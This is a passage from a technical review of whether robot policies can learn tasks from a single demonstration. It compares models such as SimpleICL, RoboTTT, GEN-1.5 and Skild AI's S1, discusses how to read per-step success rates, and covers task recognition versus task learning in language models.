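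Chen and colleagues also replaced the objects in front of the robot with unfamiliar ones, and success fell only from 62% to 58%. This is encouraging evidence of object transfer from a human video, though the average combines new colours with new shapes. For comparison, the best language-instructed policy reached 56% after fine-tuning on 50 robot demonstrations of each task. But HOST also needed a lot of robot data. Its first training stage used 193,462 robot recordings, while its second used only 5,847 human videos, and it did poorly without the first stage.

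Paired human videos are scarce, so some researchers generate them. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VA 2.0, a model from the company Robbyant that also predicts future video and actions. As in *Zero-WAM*, software edits the first frame of a robot recording to show human hands, and a video generator animates the result. This produced more than 50,000 pairs covering over 5,000 tasks.

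There is much less evidence that LingBot-VA 2.0 can follow a human video. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on four tasks in one scene with three plates and seven objects, using 15 demonstrations per task. They show pictures of the robot doing four new tasks in that scene after receiving a human video, but give no success rate. In two of the new tasks, the robot put a familiar cup on a different plate. The most novel task was putting a calabash, a kind of gourd, on the green plate, because none of the fine-tuning tasks involved moving the calabash. These results show that the model can sometimes recombine objects and plates in a scene it was fine-tuned on.

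### Which parts of the video should the robot copy?

If a video shows a person slowly picking up a mug by its handle, a robot could copy the choice of object, the grasp, the path or the speed. *In-Context Robot Learning Made Simple* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that a policy can't learn to follow a video until someone decides which of these matter. Li, Han and colleagues want the policy to copy the type of action, the object, the order of steps and the part of the object that the person holds, and to ignore the object's exact position, the speed of movement, the look of the hand and the background. They accept that other tasks may need a different list.

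Li and colleagues' policy, SimpleICL, compresses the video into 128 vectors and passes them to a model that predicts both future video and actions. They put most of their effort into the training data. They recorded several tasks in each scene, made small changes to the scene, and paired human videos from one version with robot recordings from another, so copying the hand's position from the video would give the wrong robot motion. Without this cross-pairing, the success rate with a moved target fell from 79% to 51%, and the robot went to where the object had been in the video.

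The main tests covered eight real tasks absent from training, such as weighing an object, wiping a plate and pressing a soap dispenser. At least six also used new objects. Easy scenes allowed only one task, medium scenes allowed several, and hard scenes allowed several versions of the same task, such as wiping either of two neighbouring plates. π0.5 and Fast-WAM, another model that predicts future video, received written instructions instead of videos.

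| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleICL | 81% | 70% | 68% |
| Fast-WAM | 80% | 65% | 42% |
| π0.5 | 72% | 47% | 31% |

SimpleICL beat Fast-WAM by only one point in easy scenes, which is almost no evidence that the video helped. Its 26-point lead in hard scenes is stronger evidence, but that lead depends partly on how precisely the written instructions identified the right plate. SimpleICL also had training data designed for this kind of choice.

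In simulation, removing the video prompt lowered success across seven new tasks from 66% to 26%, but the demonstrator in these simulations was also a robot. Removing the prediction of future video lowered success to 18%. That change reduced success just as much in a test where the policy could mostly succeed without the video prompt, which suggests that it weakened the policy's control in general.

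Li and colleagues also measured how often the robot followed the demonstrated grasp, for example taking a cup by its handle or its body. When the training data showed each object held in different ways, the robot followed the video in 82% of attempts on average. When each object had only one grasp in training, this fell to 49%. The order of steps was much easier to learn, and the robot followed it in 96% and 94% of attempts in the corresponding tests. As Patel and colleagues warned, whether a policy copies a grasp depends on its training data.

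### RoboTTT: storing the video in weights

HOST and SimpleICL keep the video, or a compressed version of it, in the policy's input. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the video in a small set of weights that keep changing while the robot works. It adds these "fast weights" to GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA.

At each time step t, the model computes a key k_t, a value v_t and a query q_t, as attention does. It then updates the fast weights W and uses them to produce an output:

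W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇L(W_{t−1}), where L(W) = ‖f_W(k_t) − v_t‖²

output_t = f_{W_t}(q_t)

Here f_W is a small network with weights W, and η sets the size of the update. The first line stores the key-value pair by adjusting W so that the network produces the value when given the key. The second line uses the stored pairs to compute an output for the current query.

In an invented example, f_W(k) is W·k, W starts at (0, 0) and η is 0.5. The person in the video first inserts a battery, with key (1, 0) and value 3, and then a switch, with key (0, 1) and value −1. The gradient of L is 2(W·k − v)k. For the battery this is (−6, 0), so W becomes (3, 0). For the switch it is (0, 2), so W becomes (3, −1). When the robot later reaches the first step, the query (1, 0) returns 3, the battery's value, and at the second step the query (0, 1) returns −1, the switch's value. The model no longer needs the video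 frames because W holds what they showed.

The real f_W is a two-layer network, and each of the 16 layers that produce actions has one. Its size is fixed, so a longer video doesn't slow the robot down as it would with attention, which has to compare the query with every stored key.

| Part of the model | During training | While the robot works |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, attention layers, and the matrices that produce keys, values and queries | Changes | Fixed |
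| Starting fast weights, W₀ | Change | Fixed, and used to start each rollout |
| Current fast weights, W | Change at every time step | Change at every time step |

Training also adjusts the starting weights W₀ and the matrices so that these updates store useful information. Finn and colleagues also trained starting weights that could be corrected quickly, but in their robot experiments they computed the correction from the demonstrator's actions, whereas RoboTTT's update only has to match keys to values.

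To teach the model to follow human demonstrations, Jiang and colleagues joined a human video and a robot recording of the same task into one training sequence. The video updates the fast weights, but the action loss covers only the robot recording. The model can therefore lower its loss by storing information from the video that helps predict the robot's later actions.

They tested this on assembling small electrical circuits. The 80 configurations differed in their components, order of assembly and number of pieces. The team used 20 for training and held out 60. For each training configuration, they recorded 5 to 20 videos of a person building the circuit by hand while the robot stood idle. The written instruction was always "assemble circuit", so it did not specify which circuit to build.

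After seeing one human video of a held-out configuration, RoboTTT built the circuit in six of ten attempts. The baseline replaced the fast weights with Gated DeltaNet, another kind of fixed-size memory. It failed all ten attempts, picking up the wrong components or assembling them in the wrong order. With partial credit, RoboTTT scored 65% and the baseline scored 33%. The difference in successes is unlikely to be chance, but ten attempts can cover at most ten of the 60 held-out configurations.

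The robot had trained on six hours of circuit assembly with the same parts, so the video had to convey which parts to use and in what order for each new arrangement. This resembles the block towers that Duan and colleagues used in 2017, although RoboTTT worked from camera images and had to fit real components together. In a separate test with written instructions for the circuit, RoboTTT succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. The human video therefore seems to have been about as useful as a written description, but neither was compared with a robot demonstration of the same circuit.

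### Is this still learning without gradient updates?

Under a strict definition, RoboTTT does not do in-context learning, because it takes a gradient step at every moment of the video and of its own attempt. Huang and colleagues define in-context learning for robots as adaptation with all neural parameters fixed during deployment, and they use separate notation for the weights that change in test-time training.

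On a looser reading, the fast weights are the model's memory, and updating them is part of running it. Every rollout starts again from W₀, so the robot forgets the circuit afterwards, just as a prompted policy does when someone removes the recording. Nobody has to choose a loss or start a training run for the new circuit. The arithmetic also makes the boundary hard to draw. In the battery example, the gradient step simplifies to

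W + (v − W·k)k

which adds the error, multiplied by the key, to what is already stored. This is the delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet uses a version of it. Jiang and colleagues describe that baseline as working without gradient descent at test time, yet for a linear memory the two descriptions refer to the same calculation.

The looser reading fits RoboTTT well because its weight changes are temporary and follow a rule fixed in training. It fits *WAM-TTT* (2026) less well. Before the robot moves, WAM-TTT trains on a few human videos over multiple gradient steps, partly by learning to predict the videos' frames. It then freezes the adapted weights, which the robot can reuse. This is closer to fine-tuning a small part of the model, although it needs no robot demonstrations of the new task.

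*WAM-TTT* reports average task progress of 46.2% on nine tasks in unfamiliar homes, compared with 32.5% for the underlying model without human videos. When the model received the videos as ordinary input, progress was only 7.1%, but it had not been pretrained to use them that way. On one task, progress was 44.4% with no video, 50.0% with a better-designed version of video input, and 66.7% with *WAM-TTT*.

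## What have the largest robot models done from a single demonstration?

ICRT learned from about 3,000 robot recordings how to follow a demonstration. In August 2026, two companies described models that also take a demonstration as input but were trained on far more data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* presents a model that had been in training for more than eight months, and Skild AI's *Introducing S1* includes experiments with up to 100,000 hours of recordings. Both models carried out tasks after one demonstration, with their weights fixed. Generalist tested simple actions such as opening a jar, while Skild AI tested tasks lasting up to ten minutes, such as potting a plant. The companies measured all the success rates themselves.

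### GEN-1.5: a prompt of a few seconds

GEN-1.5 takes in video, other sensor readings, the robot's position and language, and outputs 100 actions per second. Its input covers 30 seconds, so a recording of a ten-minute job would not fit. To prompt it, a user inserts a recording of 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot's own recent observations fill the rest. The recording includes actions as well as images, and comes either from a person using a pair of handheld grippers or from the robot itself.

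Across ten short tasks, including handling zippers, opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. Generalist reports a standard deviation of 10 percentage points but doesn't say what it measures. If it measures the spread between tasks, the robot probably attempted each task more than ten times, because with ten attempts per task, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 16 points.

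Generalist reports no success rate for trials without a prompt or with a conflicting demonstration. The closest thing to such a test is a live recording in which the robot unzips a pencil pouch and then, after receiving a different prompt, takes money out of it. But the pouch was presumably closed the first time and open the second, so the state of the pouch was also a strong clue about what to do.

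It is also unclear how new the ten tasks were. Generalist writes that nobody had engineered them into the pretraining data, but they could still have been in it. The data includes activities in homes, warehouses and factories, and the home recordings could easily include zippers and jar lids.

When its prompt contained both pouch demonstrations, the model performed one task and then the other, adding regrasping and repositioning movements that appear in neither recording. A demonstration recorded in a simulator also worked on the real robot, including with objects in new positions and of new sizes, although the pretraining data contained no simulation. In some cases, the robot could copy a person who did the task with bare hands in front of its cameras. Generalist gives no success rates for these results and says that skills learned from a prompt are more brittle than those learned by fine-tuning.

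### The banana and the dustpan

Generalist's most striking examples of adaptation came from versions of GEN-1.5 whose weights had been changed by fine-tuning. One was fine-tuned on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot had a banana instead of a brush, it swept with that, and when it had a dustpan, it used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl.

Another version, fine-tuned for ten gradient steps on five minutes of jar opening, also twisted the lids off new cups and bottles. A third, fine-tuned for a single step on putting a block in a bowl, removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl. These examples suggest that very light fine-tuning can generalise widely, but they don't show that a demonstration in the input would have the same effect. Generalist doesn't report a test in which the unmodified model was shown a brush demonstration and the robot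 was then given a banana.

According to Generalist, this kind of improvisation gets stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps, presumably because the model stays closer to its pretrained state. Prompted skills are brittle, however, so a prompted model may not improvise the most even though it has had no fine-tuning.

Generalist searched 1,891,392 scenes from its pretraining data for precedents for the sweeping task, ranking them by how closely their written descriptions matched a query. It found that the closest matches bore little resemblance to the dustpan behaviour, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, the data contains no dustpan used this way.

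The search makes it unlikely that many scenes in the data were described as lifting a block with a dustpan and tipping it into a bowl. But the same movement could still appear in scenes whose descriptions don't mention it. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Generalist had more than 500,000 hours of data by April 2026. If the 1.9 million scenes cover all of that, they average about 16 minutes each, so a scene labelled "tidying the kitchen" could easily include four seconds of someone emptying a dustpan.

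A language search can also miss similar movements with other objects, such as tipping chopped onions off a board into a pan. A stronger check would be to compare the recorded movements themselves, as He and colleagues did for their cup-grasping policy. Generalist doesn't describe either kind of search for the ten tasks in its one-shot test.

### S1: trained to follow a video

Skild AI trained S1 to follow demonstrations from the start. In its training data, only a demonstration specifies the task. The demonstration can come from a different scene, camera angle or body, so the policy has to infer which objects correspond to those in the demonstration and how far the task has progressed. The data combines recordings of people steering robots, recordings from wearable or handheld devices, first-person videos of people, and simulation. Skild AI says it spends three times as much on quality control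 as on collecting data.

The company shows S1 doing four long tasks that were not in its training data: potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. For the plant, the robot started work 11 minutes after a person began recording the demonstration. Setting up the scene had taken another 22 minutes.

To measure how much the video helped, Skild AI trained two sets of policies on the same data, with the same computing power and nearly the same architecture. One set received a demonstration and the other a written instruction.

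| Test tasks | Training data | With a demonstration | With an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 1,000 hours | 43% | 53% |
| Seen in training | 100,000 hours | 96% | 89% |
| Unseen | 100,000 hours | 66% | 9% |

The second row is less reliable than the other two because it comes from *Skild AI S1* (Kira, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog. Skild AI confirms in its own text that demonstrations began to work better than instructions on seen tasks as the data grew.

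With 1,000 hours of training data, instructions worked better than videos. Skild AI suggests that a policy with little training data can fit the wrong details of a video, because a video contains much more detail than a short instruction. The sweater-folding policy, which trained on only three folds, also did better with instructions.

The 57-point difference on unseen tasks is strong evidence that the policy given a demonstration uses it, because both policies were trained on the same recordings. It is weaker evidence about the limits of language instructions, because Skild AI doesn't say whether the language policy received one instruction for the whole task or a new one for each step. Step-by-step coaching of the kind that helped π0.7 might have raised the language policy's 9% considerably.

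The 66% may not apply to the network in the videos either. Skild AI ran the comparison on a filtered subset of its data, while its chief executive, Deepak Pathak, spoke of "millions of hours" in an interview (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*).

### What does 66% per step mean for a whole task?

Skild AI's scores are average success rates per step. When the robot failed a step, a person corrected the result so that the robot could attempt the next one. Failures early in a task therefore don't lower the scores for later steps, and the average doesn't show how often the robot could finish a whole task alone.

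NVIDIA, which works with Skild AI, also describes the 66% as success at each step. Mossalgue, in *Skild’s S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video*, instead calls the score cumulative, which would normally mean that an early failure counts against every later step. Skild AI's description fits the per-step reading better, since the human help was meant to allow every step to be graded. Mossalgue is right, though, that the rate of unassisted completion is unknown.

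Suppose a task has ten steps, each with the same chance p of success, and that the result of one step doesn't affect the next. The chance of completing all ten without help is p¹⁰:

| Success per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 66% | 1.6% |
| 86% | 22% |
| 96% | 66% |

To finish half of its attempts, the robot would need to succeed at about 93% of steps.

Real steps are not independent. A pot placed at the wrong angle can make every later step fail, while a robot that starts in an easy scene may do every step well. Suppose 66 of 100 attempts go perfectly and the other 34 fail at every step. The per-step average and the whole-task rate are then both 66%. If the robot instead always fails one of ten steps and succeeds at the other nine about 73% of the time, the average is still 66%, but it never finishes the task. The whole-task rate could therefore be anywhere from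 0% to 66%, or slightly higher if people sometimes stepped in when the robot would have recovered by itself.

The videos suggest that the independence assumption is too pessimistic for at least some tasks. If each step succeeded independently 66% of the time, a 30-step task would succeed about four times in a million, yet Skild AI presents autonomous runs with dozens of steps. Either the steps in those runs were much more reliable than the average step in the benchmark, or success at one step made success at the next more likely. Publishing only the best runs could also contribute, but it could not plausibly make up for odds that low.

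GEN-1.5's 59% is an average success rate for short tasks, so it can't be compared directly with S1's 66%.

### Moved objects, swapped objects

Skild AI also tested how well its policies coped with changed scenes, using five levels of difficulty:

| Level | Change to the scene |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | All objects shifted by 15 cm and turned by 30 degrees |
| 3 | All objects shifted by 30 cm and turned by 45 degrees |
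| 4 | All objects replaced by others with the same use, with height changes of about 15 cm |
| 5 | Objects placed so that the other arm has to do half the actions |

One experiment measured these changes relative to the training data, using a familiar task that had varied little in training. At level 5, success fell by up to three times as much for the language-instructed policy as for the demonstration-prompted one. Skild AI attributes this to the prompt, which can show a plan suited to the new scene. If the demonstration already showed the new arrangement, as this explanation implies, the experiment doesn't test whether the policy can relate one arrangement to another.

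A separate experiment varied how much the scene in front of the robot differed from the demonstration. The policy was robust to moved objects and to the replacements at level 4, and its success dropped substantially only when half the actions had to switch arms. The level 4 result is more relevant to object transfer because the robot had to use different objects from those in the video.

The scope of this result is hard to judge because Skild AI doesn't list the objects, and "the same use" could mean a different mug or something of a very different shape. The company also held the training conditions fixed, so the robot may have had familiar objects in front of it, with unusual ones only in the video. A policy could then do well by recognising a familiar task from the scene, without matching the objects in the video to those in front of it. Testing the same replacements on an unseen task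 would largely rule out that explanation.

In Skild AI's most suggestive example, a single run, the demonstration showed a person watering a plant with a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water and used that instead. Nobody specified for S1 which parts of the two containers corresponded, whereas Thompson and colleagues had to do this for their watering cans. There is no success rate for this substitution, and pouring from a cup is common enough that the training data may well have included it.

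In other examples, the robot topped up a glass already nearly full of juice, and handled an egg carefully after a demonstration in which the person dropped it. Copying the recorded movement would have given a worse result in both cases. These examples support Skild AI's view that S1 treats the demonstration as a goal, not just a path to copy.

### How many training demonstrations is one prompt worth?

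Skild AI fine-tuned its language-instructed policy on different numbers of demonstrations of unseen tasks, from 1 to 2,000. The fine-tuned policy's success rate passed the prompted policy's 66% at about 380 demonstrations and reached 86% at 2,000. The company estimated the 380 figure by interpolating between the numbers of demonstrations it tested.

NVIDIA estimates that collecting 380 demonstrations could take a person 50 to 100 hours, or roughly 8 to 16 minutes each. At the same pace, 2,000 would take about 260 to 530 hours. That might be worthwhile for a team that needs a robot to do one job reliably for years, but it would make little sense for a job that changes every week.

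Prompting compares much less well with fine-tuning in Generalist's results. Fine-tuning GEN-1.5 for ten gradient steps on about 50 demonstrations per task (five minutes of data) raised its average success from 59% to 83%. One gradient step on about ten demonstrations (one minute of data) gave 66.5% success on a held-out task. In some cases, though, prompting did better than one to five gradient steps on the same data.

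| Model | One demonstration, weights fixed | After fine-tuning | Data for fine-tuning, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | 59% of attempts | 83% of attempts | About 50 demonstrations |
| Skild AI's policies | 66% of steps | 86% of steps | 2,000 demonstrations |

Part of the difference must come from the tasks. Generalist's demonstrations last about six seconds, while Kira says Skild AI's test tasks take four to eight minutes. Generalist also prompted and fine-tuned the same model, whereas Skild AI compared its prompted policy with a different policy that it fine-tuned, which started far behind at only 9% on unseen tasks.

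Skild AI doesn't report results from fine-tuning the prompted policy. That could well work best, since RICL got its highest scores by combining fine-tuning with examples in the input. A company could start a robot on a new job with one video, then fine-tune the policy on the steps that fail most often.

Generalist's fine-tuning also changes the model unusually little, with ten steps altering the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist takes this as a sign that fine-tuning slightly rearranges existing knowledge. It likens such adaptation, whether by prompt or by a single gradient step, to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. If this is right, the number of demonstrations that one prompt replaces will depend heavily on how close the new task is to the pretraining data.

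### Does a model have to be trained to follow demonstrations?

Generalist says it never trained GEN-1.5 to learn from demonstrations. The company trained the model on randomly chosen, continuous stretches of recording, with no paired demonstrations, special architecture or extra objective. A demonstration in the prompt is even slightly unnatural for the model, because the sudden jump from the demonstration to the live scene never occurs in a continuous recording. The company discovered this ability to learn from a prompt after it found that fine-tuning needed fewer and fewer steps and then tried the model without fine-tuning.

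Skild AI, by contrast, built its training around demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) argues that in-context learning does not seem to arise naturally in robot models as it does in language models, and that developers often need to train for it. The article discusses GEN-1.5 as one of four results showing that the method scales, along with S1, LingBot-VA 2.0 and a model from Rhoda that uses human videos as prompts.

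The results of *WAM-TTT* and RICL support Paxton's view, because in both cases ordinary training had not taught the underlying model to use demonstrations in its input. But these models were trained on much less varied data than GEN-1.5, so the ability might still emerge at a larger scale.

Generalist's own explanation makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears. The company suggests that physical work is repetitive. If a warehouse worker packs an item every eight seconds, a 30-second stretch contains three complete cycles, and a model can predict the third more accurately by using the first two. Fu and colleagues deliberately created the same kind of repetition by joining recordings of one task end to end. GEN-1.5 may therefore have been trained extensively to follow demonstrations without anyone planning it. This also fits Chan and colleagues' finding that repetition within a training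 sequence makes a network more likely to use the examples it is given.

Training the same model on recordings with the repeated cycles removed could test this. Generalist reports no such experiment and calls the cause difficult to pinpoint. It also doesn't show how one-shot success changed over the eight months of pretraining. Its published curve shows falling error in predicting the next action, which could happen even if the model wasn't getting better at using demonstrations.

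Skild AI's study shows that training with demonstrations works, and works better with more data, which is consistent with the smaller studies of task diversity. It doesn't show that such training is necessary, because the comparison policy received instructions in words. To show that it is necessary, Skild AI would need to give a demonstration to a model trained on ordinary continuous recordings, as Generalist did.

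Both companies could be right about their own kind of prompt. GEN-1.5's standard prompt contains images and actions from a gripper, so the model can treat the live attempt as another cycle of the same activity. S1 has to relate a video of a person in one place to a robot in another. Continuous recordings rarely cut from one to the other, so a model has little opportunity to learn that connection without being specifically trained to. Generalist's bare-hand demonstrations are a possible counterexample, but the company says only that they work in some cases, and in those demonstrations the robot's own cameras record the person.

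### What outsiders can't check

Neither company has released its model's weights or training data. They also don't report how many attempts their main scores are based on, so outsiders can't calculate how uncertain the 59% and 66% are. Generalist names several of its test tasks, but Skild AI doesn't list the tasks in its internal benchmarks, so outsiders can't judge how new the "unseen" ones were. Skild AI has promised further posts on how it trains S1.

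Skild AI has commercial customers, and NVIDIA describes robots that use the company's software to help assemble computer systems, with one workflow that includes fastening 16 screws. NVIDIA doesn't say that these robots learned the work from a single demonstration. Pathak told Wessling that the technology was "not quite" ready for people's homes.

Later releases have addressed other problems. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), published in September, describes a robot policy that learned to play football in simulation by competing against recent versions of itself. That involves further training, so it adds no evidence about prompting. In October, Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduced Dream-1, a model designed to control two-armed robots that were not in its training data, without any demonstrations from those robots. Dream Labs sells access to it through a public interface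 from $3 an hour, so outside researchers can test it on tasks and objects they choose. According to Kira, S1 had no such interface at the end of August.

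## Does a demonstration teach a new skill or select a known one?

Generalist compares prompting GEN-1.5 to reminding it of something it nearly knows, while Skild AI presents flipping a pancake as something S1 had never done before the video. A demonstration could affect a trained policy in at least three ways:

| Effect of the demonstration | Example | What the policy knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
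| Selects a known skill | The mug goes in the blue bowl, not the red one | The whole task |
| Combines known skills | The robot opens a drawer, puts the mug in and closes it | Each step, but not this sequence |
| Conveys a new movement | The robot spins the mug on its base | How to control the arm, but nothing like this spin |

Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish between identifying a familiar routine, composing known relations and teaching an unfamiliar rule. Any of these can produce a success on an "unseen task", so it is impossible to tell from a success rate which one occurred without knowing the training data.

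### Recognising a task and learning one

Language-model researchers met this problem first. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished task recognition, in which the examples only help a model identify a task it knows from pretraining, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new rule from the examples. A model that only recognises the task doesn't need to know which example input goes with which label:

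p(answer | new input, example pairs) = p(answer | new input, example inputs, example labels)

Pan and colleagues tested this distinction on 16 text-classification datasets. In one condition they assigned the example labels at random, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". A model could still recognise that the task was to judge sentiment, but it could not learn the correct labels from the examples. In another condition they replaced the labels with numbers and changed which number stood for which label from prompt to prompt, so the model had to learn the pairing from the examples.

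Even models with 350 million weights beat chance when the labels were random, but larger models and more examples hardly helped. When the labels were replaced with numbers, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with the normal labels. Pan and colleagues caution that this could still be an advanced form of recognition, because the models might be relating the numbers to patterns from pretraining.

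Later work suggests that the two abilities are partly separate. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that they compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced them to largely different attention heads in a transformer. Some heads push the model towards the set of possible labels, and others towards the correct one.

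*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a further step, whether language models can combine rules given in a prompt. It gave 17 models prompts that define endings for made-up words. In one example, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt includes "big one zud" becoming "zud-or-um", and the model has to complete "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the nearest example would answer "wug-or-um". Six models clearly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the correct one and three fell in between. Size didn't explain the split, since a model with 12 billion weights copied while one with 1.7 billion combined the rules.

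Combining also appeared late in training. In the model that Yang, Guo and colleagues followed most closely, the answer began to depend more on the requested word than on the nearest example somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training text. Accuracy rose above chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, but the model couldn't write the right answer without a list of options until about 3.6 trillion. In a smaller model, suppressing the attention heads that favoured copying didn't produce the correct answer, but training on documents that define endings and then ask for them did.

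A robot policy that looks up the nearest moment in its demonstration could be copying in a similar way. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal this, because copying and combining usually lead to the same action. The language-model result also suggests that training a policy to follow single demonstrations may not teach it to combine several, but this is only a guess, because words and arm movements are quite different.

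Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, explain why combining matters. Suppose a model treats the examples as evidence about which training task it faces:

p(task | examples) ∝ p(task) × p(examples | task)

If a task never occurred in training, p(task) is 0, and no number of examples can raise the product above 0. The model can still do the task by splitting it into steps that did occur and selecting each one in turn. Errors accumulate across these steps, so one unfamiliar or unstable step can ruin the result. Tong and colleagues assume the model already has a suitable plan, and a robot demonstration could provide roughly that.

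Their argument applies only to models that choose among training tasks. The regression networks that Raventós and colleagues trained were no longer limited to their training tasks once they had been trained on enough of them. Current language models may still do poorly on new material. On *CL-bench* (2026), a set of 1,899 tasks that require knowledge absent from pretraining, the best model tested in February, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, but several generations of models have been released since.

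### Known skills in a new order

When the sweater-folding robot competently made the wrong fold, selection had failed, because it already knew all three folds.

*Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a clear case of a demonstration setting the order of known steps. The system lets a general-purpose vision-language model control a robot arm through a few commands, such as moving 2 centimetres in one direction or closing the gripper. The robot had to put away three objects in the order shown in a video. With only the instruction "tidy up", Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 20% of the time, close to the one-in-six chance of guessing the order. With a video, it succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, and it did equally well whether a person or a robot gave the demonstration. The model could already pick up and put away objects, so it needed only the order from the video.

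Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their held-out LIBERO-Gen tabletop tasks also recombine skills from training. They call for a benchmark of entirely new movements to test whether a policy can learn such a movement from a single prompt. A program generated the training tasks, so anyone can list them and check that the held-out tasks reuse their skills. This is harder with most other robot datasets.

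### Has a demonstration taught a new movement?

ICRT's tests don't show whether a demonstration teaches a new skill or selects a known one, because Fu and colleagues define a new task as a familiar primitive applied to an unseen object. Their own recordings cover picking, pick-and-place, stacking, pushing, poking, and opening and closing drawers. They report that ICRT can also handle some primitives that resemble these, but say it is unclear how to generalise to completely unseen ones. Using pouring as a test of a new skill, for example, would require checking that it appears in neither the team's own data nor the roughly 2,000 DROID recordings used in ICRT's first training stage.

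Skild AI makes the strongest claim that a demonstration can teach a new skill. It says S1 dug a hole in soil, pressed a coffee filter into a funnel and flipped a pancake, and calls all three behaviours completely novel. It shows them in videos but gives no success rate for any of them. S1's 66% average on unseen tasks doesn't measure success on new movements alone, because it also includes new combinations of old ones.

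To judge the pancake claim, an outsider would need to know several things about the training data:

- Does it contain anyone turning over a different flat object with a tool, such as a burger or an egg?
- Does it contain the same turn of the wrist in another task, such as emptying a scoop?
- Did Skild AI check the first-person videos of people as well as the robot recordings?
- Did it compare the movements themselves, or only the written labels?

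Skild AI's post doesn't describe such a search. The first-person videos seem the most likely place to find a precedent, because people cook at home. If S1 had trained on examples of burgers being flipped, flipping the pancake would still be an impressive transfer to a new object, but S1 would not have learned the movement from the demonstration video.

Smaller studies offer some negative evidence. For example, MimicDroid had trouble with taps that move upward, and RICL had trouble with a tennis forehand. Both policies had far less training data than S1, so these results don't rule out that a larger model could do better.

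### How different does a movement have to be?

Every arm movement consists of small displacements and rotations, so even a new movement is made almost entirely of familiar steps. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on demonstrations of grasping a carrot that lay straight or at 45 degrees to the gripper. With the carrot at 90 degrees, the model succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 20% for π0.5. Each of the small model's rotation commands turns the gripper by 15 degrees, so it could make the larger turn by repeating a familiar command.

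The drawing experiments have the same ambiguity, because the Behavior Prompting Policy could have drawn new figures by combining strokes it learned in training. Measuring how closely each short stretch of a new drawing matches the training strokes would show how much the policy had to go beyond what it learned.

A demonstration can easily convey a new movement if the robot only has to copy it. MT3's plain replay, for example, can reproduce a movement that appears in no other recording. Adapting the movement when the object's shape or the scene changes partway through is harder, and a useful test has to require that.

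### Working out what unfamiliar commands do

One of Chen and colleagues' experiments resembles the language-model test with numbers as labels. They kept the robot, the model and the tasks the same, and varied only whether the six commands that move the gripper had meaningful names or arbitrary symbols, and whether the model received a written explanation of what each command does.

With arbitrary symbols and an explanation, the model did nearly as well as with the normal commands. It could also use meaningful names without an explanation, but less efficiently. With symbols alone, the model had to try each command, compare the camera images before and after, and write down what it had learned. It completed the task, putting a block or a banana on a plate, in only 1 of 20 episodes, and 23.3% of its conclusions about the symbols were correct.

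If the model recorded a meaning for all six symbols in every episode, it got 28 of 120 right, barely better than the average of about 20 expected from assigning the six directions at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently use an unfamiliar convention once it was explained in writing, but it couldn't discover one from a few movements.

This experiment suggests that a robot that follows a demonstration well may still be poor at learning from the effects of its own actions. It doesn't show that the model would fail to learn a movement from a demonstration, because nobody demonstrated the commands. It also tested only one model, and newer ones may be better at comparing images.

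### What a demonstration can't show about a new object

Some information has to come from the robot's own actions, because no recording of another object contains it. To lift an object between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force N that satisfies

2μN ≥ mg

where m is the object's mass, g is 9.8 metres per second squared, and μ describes the friction between finger and object. Suppose the demonstrated mug is empty and dry, with a mass of 0.3 kilograms and a μ of 0.5. Each finger needs to press with about 2.9 newtons. The robot then has an opaque mug of the same shape that is full of water and wet on the outside, with a mass of 0.9 kilograms and a μ of 0.25. It needs about 17.6 newtons, six times as much, and the side view of the mug may look the same.

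One failed attempt provides useful information. If the mug slips when each finger presses with 5 newtons, m/μ must be greater than about 1.0 kilograms. If it holds at 20 newtons, m/μ is at most about 4.1 kilograms. The robot can then lift the mug without knowing its mass or friction separately. The backpacks that MT3 failed on pose a similar problem, since a robot has to push a flap to find out how stiff it is.

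Huang and colleagues treat learning from the robot's own history and learning from teaching as complementary forms of in-context learning. In their assembly example, a demonstration can show the robot a new order of parts, and the robot can learn from contact during the attempt that one part fits more tightly than usual.

### RopeFormer: getting to know a rope

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RopeFormer*, applied this idea to ropes, which can respond very differently to the same arm movement. The robot had three tasks: swinging a rope in a circle with one hand, twirling it between two hands, and whipping its tip along a line. Each task had its own policy, trained in four steps:

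1. The simulator creates a rope with random properties, such as mass, stiffness and air drag. It also varies how quickly the arm responds.
2. The policy makes several attempts with that rope. The arm and rope return to the start each time, but the policy keeps its memory of what it did and how the rope moved.
3. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, adjusts the weights.
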